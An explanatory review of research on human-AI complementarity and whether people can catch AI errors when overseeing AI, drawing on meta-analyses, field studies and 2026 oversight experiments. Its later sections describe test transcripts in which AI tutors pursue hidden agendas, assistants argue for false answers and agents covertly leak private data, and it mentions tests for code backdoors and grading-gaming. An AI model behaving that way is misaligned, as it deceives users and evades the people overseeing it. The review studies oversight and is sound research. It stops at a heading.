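# What Poor Human-AI Complementarity Implies for Human Oversight of Advanced AI

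## What is complementarity, and how is it measured?

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone. It is possible because people and AI systems make partly different mistakes. The idea comes from research on human-computer interaction and decision-making, but it also matters for AI safety because many plans for overseeing AI assume that a person will notice when the AI is wrong. Researchers can test that assumption by taking cases with known answers, collecting the person's and the AI's answers to each, and counting how often the person is right when the AI is wrong.

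The most familiar plan of this kind is the human in the loop, in which a person must review or approve an AI's output before it takes effect. The reviewer's power comes from the override, the decision to reject the AI's answer and substitute another. The European Union's AI Act writes this into law. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), and "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III,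 according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Developers of the most capable systems rely on people less directly. Scalable oversight uses AI to help people supervise AI systems more capable than they are, for instance by having one model criticize another's work before a person judges it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, call this "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also mean oversight of a very large number of outputs. In a safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that well-designed assistance should let the human-AI team outperform either member alone. They also warn that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person.

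In a frontier AI audit, the human overseer works outside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor has far more to examine than a single output, but still has to recognize when something is wrong.

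### Better than the person, or better than both

A human-AI team achieves complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, when it outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. Complementarity is easy to confuse with augmentation, which only requires the team to outperform the human alone.

A team can have augmentation without complementarity. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people saw a case and an AI's prediction and then decided. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI made people much more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate than the team. On a bird classification task with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people alone were right 81% of the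 time and the team 90%, so the team showed complementarity by outperforming both people alone and the AI alone.

Augmentation is still a sensible target where law or ethics rules out full automation, because the person will make the decision anyway and what matters is whether the AI improves it. But augmentation is a poor test of oversight, because a team can beat the person and still lose to the AI. When that happens, the person's involvement has added errors overall on the measured task. This is the usual result in experiments, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found it again in *AutoAnalysis*, their latest pooling of the evidence. Many studies cannot detect the problem because they never measure the AI by itself. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in that analysis came with an AI-alone score.

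### Potential and realized effect

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond a yes-or-no verdict on complementarity by measuring how much a team could have gained and where it fell short. It starts with a loss, a number for how far an answer is from the truth. For a classification, the loss can be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right; for a price estimate, it can be the error in dollars. The *complementarity potential* is the average loss of whichever member does better overall, because that is the most loss a perfect team could remove.

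This potential has an inherent and a collaborative part. Suppose the AI is the better member on average, and let *a* be the AI's loss on a case and *h* the human's. The inherent part is the average of max(0, *a* − *h*), the loss the team would avoid by taking the human's answer wherever it is better. The collaborative part is the average of min(*a*, *h*), the loss that remains even if the team always picks the better answer. To remove it, the team has to produce an answer that neither member had. The two quantities add up to *a* on every case, so their averages add up to the whole potential. The *complementarity effect* is the loss the team actually avoids, measured as the better member's average loss minus the team's.

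Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with 25 imaginary cases. The AI gets 13 wrong, the human gets 15 wrong, and both fail on 5. The potential is therefore 13, of which 8 is inherent (only the AI was wrong) and 5 is collaborative (both were wrong). The team makes 9 errors, so the effect is 4, or 31% of the potential. This effect is a net figure, and the total score alone doesn't show the gains and losses behind it. The team adopted the human's correct answer on 3 cases and solved 3 that both members had gotten wrong, but it also got 2 wrong that the AI had right.

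Hemmer and colleagues named two sources of complementarity potential and ran an experiment on each. With *information asymmetry*, one team member has facts that the other lacks, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient and the AI has only the scan. With *capability asymmetry*, both have the same facts but process them differently.

In the experiment on information, participants estimated the prices of 15 houses from tabular data such as location and size. Each gave an estimate, saw the AI's, then gave a final one. Some participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI never received. The photographs raised the inherent potential from about $43,000 to $62,000, and participants who saw them used more of it, an average of 45% compared with 34%. With photographs, the human-AI team's average error was $148,009, clearly better than the AI's $163,080. Without them, it was $160,095,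 which was not a significant improvement over the AI alone.

The experiment on capability used distorted images and two AI models, one of which the researchers had trained to do well on images that people find hard. Both models had an error rate of about 27% on the 15 test images, but teams with the specially trained model made errors on 14.6% of images, against 24.7% for teams with the ordinary one. This large difference partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers chose images that would keep the two models' errors distinct. On the full test set, the specially trained model was less accurate than the ordinary one. The result is good evidence that people can exploit a large potential for complementarity when it exists, but not of how often it exists. Participants in both experiments also committed to their own answer before seeing the AI's, which a reviewer who starts from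 the AI's output does not do.

### Counting the cases that matter

Complementarity is easier to measure when each answer is either right or wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares the human's answer with the AI's on each item and defines two quantities. The *opportunity*, Ω, is the share of cases in which the human is right and the AI is wrong, so overriding the AI helps. The *risk*, R, is the share in which the human is wrong and the AI is right, so overriding the AI does harm.

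An invented example with 100 cases shows how they fit together.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 55 | 10 (Ω) | 65 |
| **Human wrong** | 15 (R) | 20 | 35 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

An *oracle* is a hypothetical selector that picks the correct answer whenever the human or the AI has it. It fails only on the 20 cases that both get wrong, so it scores 80. Its accuracy is the upper bound for any team that chooses between the two answers.

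The general formula takes a few lines. Let B be the share of cases that both get right. Then:

- AI accuracy = B + R
- human accuracy = B + Ω
- oracle accuracy = B + R + Ω

The oracle's accuracy therefore equals the AI's accuracy plus Ω, and also the human's accuracy plus R. The more accurate of the human and the AI has the smaller gap to the oracle, so the oracle's gain over it is the smaller of Ω and R, which is 10 points here.

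*Realized complementarity* is the part of this gain an actual team achieves. A team that scores 72 beats the AI by 2 of a possible 10 points, so it realizes a fifth of the gain. A team that scores 68 realizes none of it, even though it beats the human alone by 3 points. The denominator matters when comparing studies, because Hemmer and colleagues would divide the first team's 2 points by all 30 of the AI's errors, which gives about 7% for the same performance.

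The team's score also doesn't show how often the reviewer was right to override the AI. If the reviewer starts from the AI's answers and keeps or replaces each one, the team's accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the good overrides minus the bad ones. A team could reach 72 with 4 good overrides and 2 bad ones, or with all 10 good ones and 8 bad ones. The second reviewer catches every error that a person could have caught, but also raises many false alarms. Whether the second reviewer is worse depends on how much harm a missed error does.

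Average accuracies alone do not determine Ω or the oracle's score, which also depend on how much the human's and the AI's errors overlap. Suppose the AI still scores 70 and the human 65. If the human fails on every case that the AI fails on, the oracle scores 70 and Ω is zero, so the human has nothing to add. If they never fail on the same case, the oracle scores 100. If their errors were statistically independent, both would fail on 10.5% of cases (0.35 × 0.30) and the oracle would score 89.5. The oracle scores only 80 in the example because they fail on the same cases more often than that, as one would expect if some cases are just hard.

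Two studies show why the overlap needs measuring. On 3,957 safety-related items, Shi and colleagues found that the majority answer of unassisted human raters was right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%, with Ω at 12.7% and R at 15.5%. The oracle would score 78.0%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger AI (68.9%) and weaker human raters (49.9%), with Ω at 8.9%, which implies that R was 27.9% and that the oracle would score 77.8%. The ceilings are almost the same, but the overseer's job is much harder in the second study. When exactly one of the two was right, it was the human about 45% of the time in the first study and only about 24% of the time in the second, where a reviewer who trusted their own judgement in every such dispute would do far more harm than good.

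### What help does to the human's answers

There are two common ways to combine human and AI answers. *Routing*, also called hybridization, keeps the answers separate and uses a rule to decide which one to use in each case. The rule might accept the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is high and use the human's otherwise. *Assistance* shows people the AI's output before they judge. This can supply facts they lacked, but it can also produce *over-reliance*, in which a person accepts a wrong answer from the AI that they would have avoided without its help.

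To detect this, Shi and colleagues split human accuracy by whether the AI was right. They call human accuracy q0 on the cases the AI gets wrong and q1 on the cases it gets right. In the 100-case example, q0 is 10 out of 30, or 33%, and q1 is 55 out of 70, or 79%. Ω is q0 multiplied by the AI's error rate.

Suppose that assistance moves the human towards the AI's answers, so that the human is now right on 60 of the AI's 70 correct cases and on 5 of its 30 errors. Human accuracy is still 65, and from that number alone, assistance would appear to have made no difference. But q0, the most important measure for anyone relying on people to catch the AI's errors, has fallen from 33% to 17%. Ω has also halved, and the oracle's ceiling has dropped from 80 to 75.

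### What the oracle leaves out

The oracle can only choose between the human's answer and the AI's, so its score leaves out the collaborative part of Hemmer and colleagues' potential, which comes from answers that neither would reach alone. In their example, a radiologist suspects cancer and an AI reports none. If the radiologist learns which regions of the scan drove the AI's result and considers them alongside the patient's history, they may reach the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour. In the 100-case example, a team that found the correct answer in some of the 20 cases both get wrong alone could score above 80.

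It is unclear how much this adds. In the house-price experiment, the teams' average estimate was more accurate than either member's on 3 of the 15 houses, but this can happen when the team's estimate falls between one that is too high and one that is too low. Across all cases, the collaborative effect was negative in both experiments because people also made answers worse when the AI was right. Many oversight questions leave even less room for improvement. If the question is whether a transcript shows deception, yes or no, a human and an AI who are both wrong have given the same answer, so no disagreement prompts them to look again.

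Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point to three limits of the measure in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. Researchers can compute it only once they know the correct answers, so it describes past performance and does not show whether a reviewer should override the AI on the current case. It is also relative, so a human and an AI who both perform poorly can achieve complementarity by doing slightly better together than either does alone. Finally, it does not account for the time and effort needed to achieve the gain.

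Ω and R also count every case equally, which is a problem for oversight. A missed typing error and a missed act of sabotage each lower the score by one. Hemmer and colleagues' version allows a larger loss for missing the sabotage, but someone has to decide how much larger.

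## How often do people who check an AI improve on it?

In most experiments, people working with an AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. Field studies of judges and hiring managers suggest that overriding an algorithm often does harm. A minority of people improve on the algorithm, and in one unusual case, child-welfare workers partly made up for the errors of a broken one.

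### The pooled experiments

Two meta-analyses by the same team combine the experimental evidence. The first, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is the source of the hotel-review and bird examples above. The team started with 5,126 papers and kept the 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well the human, the AI and the combination each performed. Most used older, non-generative kinds of AI. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are closely relevant to keeping a human in the loop.

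The second, *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI. Vaccaro and colleagues built a pipeline of AI agents that searches for new studies, extracts their numbers and updates the results on a schedule. The run of 26 October 2026 drew on 420 papers. Each paper had to report scores for the human alone and for the human and AI together, but did not have to report scores for the AI alone.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and quality, so both analyses convert the results into a common unit called Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

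*g* = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation pooled across the two groups, and J is a correction that keeps small studies from overstating the difference. For two separate groups with N participants in total, J is about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), so with 40 participants it shrinks the result by 2%. If people alone average 60 points, people with AI average 65 and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is about 0.5. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

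| | 2024 analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect sizes, team against human alone** | 370 | 1,955 |
| **Average *g*, team against human alone** | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| **Effect sizes, team against the better member** | 370 | 171 |
| **Average *g*, team against the better member** | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means the average person with AI outperforms about 70% of people without it. A *g* of −0.35 means the average team scores below about 64% of the results the better member would achieve alone.

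The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern did not depend on the older AI systems. The larger loss in the second analysis does not show that teams are getting worse. The confidence intervals overlap, and the loss shrank to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out the 8 of 54 experiments with the most unusual results. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because the benchmark is whichever member scored higher in the experiment, and that member may have scored higher partly by luck. This bias matters most when the human and the AI are about equally good.

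### Who is stronger alone

The averages combine two situations with very different results. In the 2024 analysis, when the human alone was better than the AI alone, the team beat both, with an average *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI, with an average of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. The second result is discouraging for human oversight of systems more capable than their overseers, who would be in that situation by definition.

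Augmentation follows the opposite pattern. People gain more from an AI that is better than they are, because even a reviewer who follows it only some of the time picks up many correct answers. But that reviewer also rejects many correct answers, so the team does worse than the AI alone.

The type of task mattered too. About 85% of the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, as they do when they approve or reject an AI's output. For these tasks, the average effect of combining a human and an AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was −0.27. For creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it was 0.19. With only 34 effect sizes, the gain for creation tasks was not clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

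One explanation for the gap is that creative work is easier to divide. A person can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine parts, whereas in most decision experiments both answer the whole question and the person then picks the final answer. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to establish a benefit. *AutoAnalysis* includes more such studies, and in them the teams did better against both the human alone and whichever of the human or the AI was better alone.

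The analyses differ on whether explanations help. The 2024 analysis found that showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference. In the newer studies, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. The explanations could have helped people catch errors, but they could also have raised scores by persuading people to follow a stronger AI.

These patterns suggest possible causes but don't establish them. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, although features overlap across studies. For example, an experiment that divides the labour may also have a different task, a better AI or more skilled participants. They also did not correct for multiple comparisons.

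The average results for the comparison with the better member are also a poor guide to any single application, because most of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The estimated share, called I², was 97.7% in the first analysis and 93.8% in the second. In *AutoAnalysis*, smaller experiments also showed larger gains over the human alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

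Using AI agents to extract the data adds some uncertainty. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions about which papers to include. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose data it checked. This suggests the numbers were copied correctly, but the two models could still have misread an experiment in the same way.

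### A team that did better

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants managed stock in a classroom game based on real sales data. In each period, they decided how much to order without knowing future demand or exactly when, or whether, the goods would arrive.

Each participant played under three arrangements. In the most successful one, a language model used a standard ordering formula to propose an order and explained its reasoning, and the participant decided. These teams scored 0.534 in normalized profit, compared with 0.482 for the same AI system alone. When participants saw only the formula's recommendation, they scored 0.466. In the third arrangement, the AI placed the orders and participants could give it strategic advice every four periods. These teams scored 0.464, so people improved on the AI's results when they decided on each order with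 its help, but not when they gave it occasional advice.

Baek and colleagues report that participants stepped in when the AI misread the situation, such as by missing that an order had been lost. They estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the game, did better with the AI's advice than they or the AI would have done alone. The game offered unusually good conditions for this because players faced the same problem every period and could see the effects of earlier orders. A reviewer who approves unrelated outputs may never learn which approvals were mistakes. The models in the wider benchmark, such as GPT-5 Mini, are also well behind the best systems of late 2026, and a stronger AI would leave people fewer errors to correct.

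### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Participants in experiments are often students or online workers with little at stake. Studies of professionals avoid that problem, but researchers rarely know what would have happened if the professional had followed the algorithm.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) examined this question in *Discretion in Hiring*, using data from 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but did not have to follow them. The test was useful, since workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between locations and periods. This mattered to the firms because half of their workers left within about 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

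The researchers measured how often managers overruled the test by counting the pairs of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-rated one but not the other. They divided this count by the largest number of such pairs possible for that group of applicants and vacancies, which allows a fair comparison between managers who had different applicants to choose from. The average was 22%, though this is not the share of hires that went against the test.

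Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires. Among the 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job durations 6% to 7% shorter, even when comparing managers at the same location. We would expect the opposite if managers overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed.

Hoffman and colleagues also followed applicants whom a manager passed over but the firm hired in a later month. Green applicants in this group stayed roughly 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants stayed roughly 12% longer. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, but that difference was too uncertain to be strong evidence. Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher output. Where the researchers could measure output per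 hour, they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive workers.

The main weakness is that the data show hires but not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which a green applicant turned the job down. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes this explanation less likely. The study compares managers who overruled the test more often with those who did so less often, so it shows that many exceptions were mistakes, but not that a firm would do best to forbid them all.

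### Judges who depart from a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, came closer to measuring what each person added. They studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

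A judge might override the algorithm only because she wants to release more people, which would not show that she was worse at predicting risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released commit misconduct, meaning they miss court or are arrested. If the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores and 15% of them had committed misconduct, the judge's discretion would have raised the misconduct rate by 3 percentage points.

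Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved after release, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate the misconduct rate that the algorithm would have produced. They used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random, so that different judges saw similar defendants. For defendants below a given risk score, they compared each judge's release rate with the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released. They then extended that relationship to a hypothetical judge who released everyone in the group, as the algorithm would.

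On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance when they overrode it.

The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. They did not stand out in how often they overrode the algorithm or for which kinds of defendants. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

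Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but the results for individual judges were too noisy to identify with as much confidence which ones did. It would therefore be hard to let only the better judges override it. The study also measures only misconduct before trial. That is a reasonable standard in this city, where judges are legally required to consider nothing else, but it would be too narrow for sentencing, where judges may have several aims.

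More public pressure doesn't seem to help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examined judges facing competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, but misconduct rates changed little. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon after the election.

### Radiologists who see an AI's prediction

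Radiologists seem like good candidates for complementarity because they are highly trained and often know things about the patient that the AI does not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists. Each read chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that had only the X-ray, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

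Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

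Average accuracy did not change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading but made confident radiologists less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to errors in how the radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own readings.

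The radiologists gave probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting an answer, so the study offers no simple override rate. The researchers instead measured how well the estimates ranked patients, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition receives a higher risk estimate than one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, and the best statistical combination of the AI and a radiologist who had the clinical history scored 0.88. The radiologists had something to add, but even ideal use of it would have improved on the AI only modestly.

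### The screeners who resisted wrong scores

The strongest field evidence that people can catch an algorithm's errors comes from a software fault. Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool estimated a high enough risk that a child would later be removed from home, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

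For some time after the launch, a fault fed wrong values into the model, often zeros where the files contained something else, so workers saw some scores that were too low and others that were too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those the model should have produced. Its data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

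The workers did take the tool into account. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk cases before it arrived and 71% afterwards. But they often noticed when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right to do so, since the county offered the family services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

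Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They closed 43% of the cases that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation by mistake, compared with 34% of all the cases it had marked for mandatory investigation. This suggests some ability to spot the errors, but the other 57% of the wrongly marked cases still went to investigation. Below the highest range of scores, workers showed little sign of correcting overestimates.

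This study and the one on judges used different benchmarks, so their results can't be compared directly. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges could beat an algorithm that was working as intended, while De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether screeners could compensate for one that was malfunctioning. The screeners might well have done worse than the tool if it had been working properly.

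Even so, the screeners had some advantages the bail judges lacked. They had heard the call or could look up what the caller had said, and when a score was faulty, they could find the correct information in the county's records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The judges usually decided from a short report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes and included no questions to the defendant. Much of that report contained facts the algorithm had already used.

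Extra information cannot be the whole explanation, because the hiring managers had interviews and CVs and still made poor exceptions. The kind of error probably mattered too. If a database has dropped a family's history with child services, a worker can look it up. But when an algorithm that is working properly wrongly predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date in three months, there may be nothing in the file to show the mistake.

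This explanation remains untested. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they could not remove access to the records or compare workers with different training. They also ask whether people who start the job after the tool arrives, and never learn to work without it, would notice the same errors.

### Approval rates for AI agents

The same problem now arises for people who use AI agents to write code or operate a computer. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, and developers can easily record how often users agree. A very high approval rate is not enough to show that users are approving requests without reading them, though they may be.

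An approval rate doesn't show whether a user catches harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user approves 950, or 95%. The user might have rejected exactly the 50 harmful requests, or might have rejected 50 harmless ones and approved all 10 that were harmful.

The measures from the previous section make the problem clear. Let *e* be the share of requests that the user ought to reject. Then q0 is the share of those that the user does reject, and q1 is the share of acceptable requests that the user approves. The approval rate is:

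q1 × (1 − *e*) + (1 − q0) × *e*

When *e* is small, the second term hardly affects the total, even though it contains every harmful action the reviewer approved. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. A rising approval rate could mean that the agent has become more reliable, that users have become less careful, or both.

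An approval rate is more informative when we also know how often the agent is wrong. If users approve 95% of requests but 10% are harmful, they must be approving at least half of the harmful ones, because they reject only 5% of all requests. Without the error rate, a low approval rate is no more reassuring than a high one. The better and worse bail judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and the hiring managers who overruled the test more often got worse results.

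Users can also catch mistakes after approving an action. Someone who lets an agent edit files freely, for example, may review all the changes before using them. And a rejection may only mean that the user has changed their mind about what they want. To find out whether users catch harmful actions, a developer would have to check a sample of approved and rejected requests, or insert requests it knows to be harmful in a safe test environment, and count how many of the harmful ones users stop.

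## What happens when the task is to judge AI behaviour?

Overseeing an AI system means judging, for example, whether an assistant's answer is correct, an agent's plan is safe, or a model is deceiving its user. Two 2026 studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, asked groups of lay people questions of this kind with known answers. Without AI help, the groups correctly answered 29% of the questions the AI got wrong in the first study and 37% in the second. AI help did not reliably raise that share, and in the second study people with help caught far fewer of the AI's errors. Rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's kept few of the correct answers people gave where the AI was wrong.

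### The two studies

Xu and colleagues assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and deception. They recruited more than 420 paid participants through the website Prolific, and at least three people answered each item. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times, and its most frequent answer counted as the AI's. The researchers dropped one source on which the AI scored 98%, used 40% of the remaining items to set their routing rules, and tested the rules on the other 952. On those items, the AI was 19 percentage points more accurate than the majority human answer, and the humans were right and the AI wrong in only 85 cases.

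Shi and colleagues used 3,957 items from eight datasets that they considered relevant to AI safety. Their 416 raters, also from Prolific, gave 35,613 judgements, three for each item under each of three conditions (one without AI help and two with it). Each set of three judgements was treated as a committee's, and the most common answer counted as the committee's answer. The main AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, was only about three points more accurate than committees without AI help.

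Only some of these items concern AI behaviour. About 1,200 ask whether a model's message is deceptive, whether an agent is secretly doing something it shouldn't, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Another 800 ask which of two AI replies a user preferred. The largest dataset, with 1,227 items, tests knowledge of the world's cultures, so the overall averages are only a rough guide to how well people judge what an AI has done.

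Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect AI leaves people almost nothing to correct. This excluded tests of spotting hidden backdoors in code and of spotting models that game their own grading, since the screening model scored about 96% on both. The opportunity they measured is therefore limited to tasks that are still hard for AI, and we can infer little from it about how common such tasks are.

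The raters in both studies had some experience of evaluating AI but were not experts in the subjects. Experts would surely do better on the hardest academic questions, where the human majority in the first study scored 12.5%, but it is less clear that they would be better at noticing a manipulative tutor. The AI models in the studies are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer errors on these items, and perhaps different ones.

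### Spotting deception

Xu and colleagues included three sets of transcripts and asked raters whether the AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor has a secret goal, such as getting the student to click a dubious link. In Web of Lies, an assistant may argue for wrong answers to factual questions. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary job, such as organizing emails, while trying to complete a harmful side task, such as leaking private data.

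| | Test items | Humans right | AI right | Oracle | AI errors that humans got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden Agenda** | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 7 of 11 |
| **Web of Lies** | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 7 of 11 |
| **SHADE-Arena** | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 79.7% | 14 of 27 |

These transcripts made up 19% of the test items but a third of the cases that only the humans got right, so Xu and colleagues consider deception a promising area for complementarity. They also found that people and the AI tended to notice different things. In Hidden Agenda, people caught attempts to coax out a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links and code. In SHADE-Arena, people recognized patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at noticing a wrong amount in a routine transaction.

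The SHADE-Arena figures are weaker evidence than they look, though. The raters were right on 14 of the AI's 27 errors, about what tossing a coin would achieve on a yes-or-no question, and on only 13 of the 37 items that the AI got right. Calling every transcript suspicious would have beaten both the raters and the AI, since 71 of the 106 transcripts in the full dataset were labelled "deceptive". The high oracle score mostly reflects how often two poor judges disagreed. In the other two datasets, people did clearly better than chance overall, but the AI made only 11 errors in each, too few to support strong conclusions.

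Some of the raters' apparent mistakes may also have been correct judgements. Xu and colleagues labelled a SHADE-Arena transcript deceptive only if the agent completed its harmful side task. A rater who noticed a failed attempt at sabotage would therefore lose a point, even though an overseer would want to know about the attempt. Shi and colleagues found such a case while looking for examples of over-reliance. Raters had agreed with a model that a transcript was suspicious, which contradicted the label, but the transcript contained the data theft that the model had described.

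Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that calling a statement strategically deceptive requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. A model that lies because its instructions describe a deceptive character might only be playing a part. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice might be reacting to the name without aiming to mislead her. Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe, so a statement that looks like a lie may be an honest mistake.

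Similar doubts apply to Liar's Bench, another dataset Shi and colleagues used, in which raters decide whether an AI's final message is deceptive. On the test items, committees scored 46.9% and Sonnet 46.6%, about the same as guessing. The task may be very hard, but the transcripts may also leave out facts a judge would need, or the labels may be wrong.

A game can avoid part of the labelling problem, because its designers decide who may lie. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), members of the public questioned two AI agents about a fictional incident, with up to four questions for each. One agent was instructed to tell the truth and the other was allowed to deceive. In 415 completed games, players identified the deceptive agent 56.6% of the time, a little better than chance. A simple rule based on the wording of the replies was right 75.6% of the time, because the deceptive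 agent tended to be briefer, vaguer and less helpful. The players had little at stake and the deceptive agent did not have to lie, but most players apparently did not use the clues in the replies.

People did much better at recognizing physical danger. In SafeAgentBench, the task is to judge whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where the committees and Sonnet disagreed about tasks described in detail. The committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees would have accepted. The committees were also somewhat too cautious, refusing 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted, while Sonnet refused one safe task that they rightly accepted. Most adults can picture a household accident, which may be why lay judgement was so useful here.

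### A weaker judge with different blind spots

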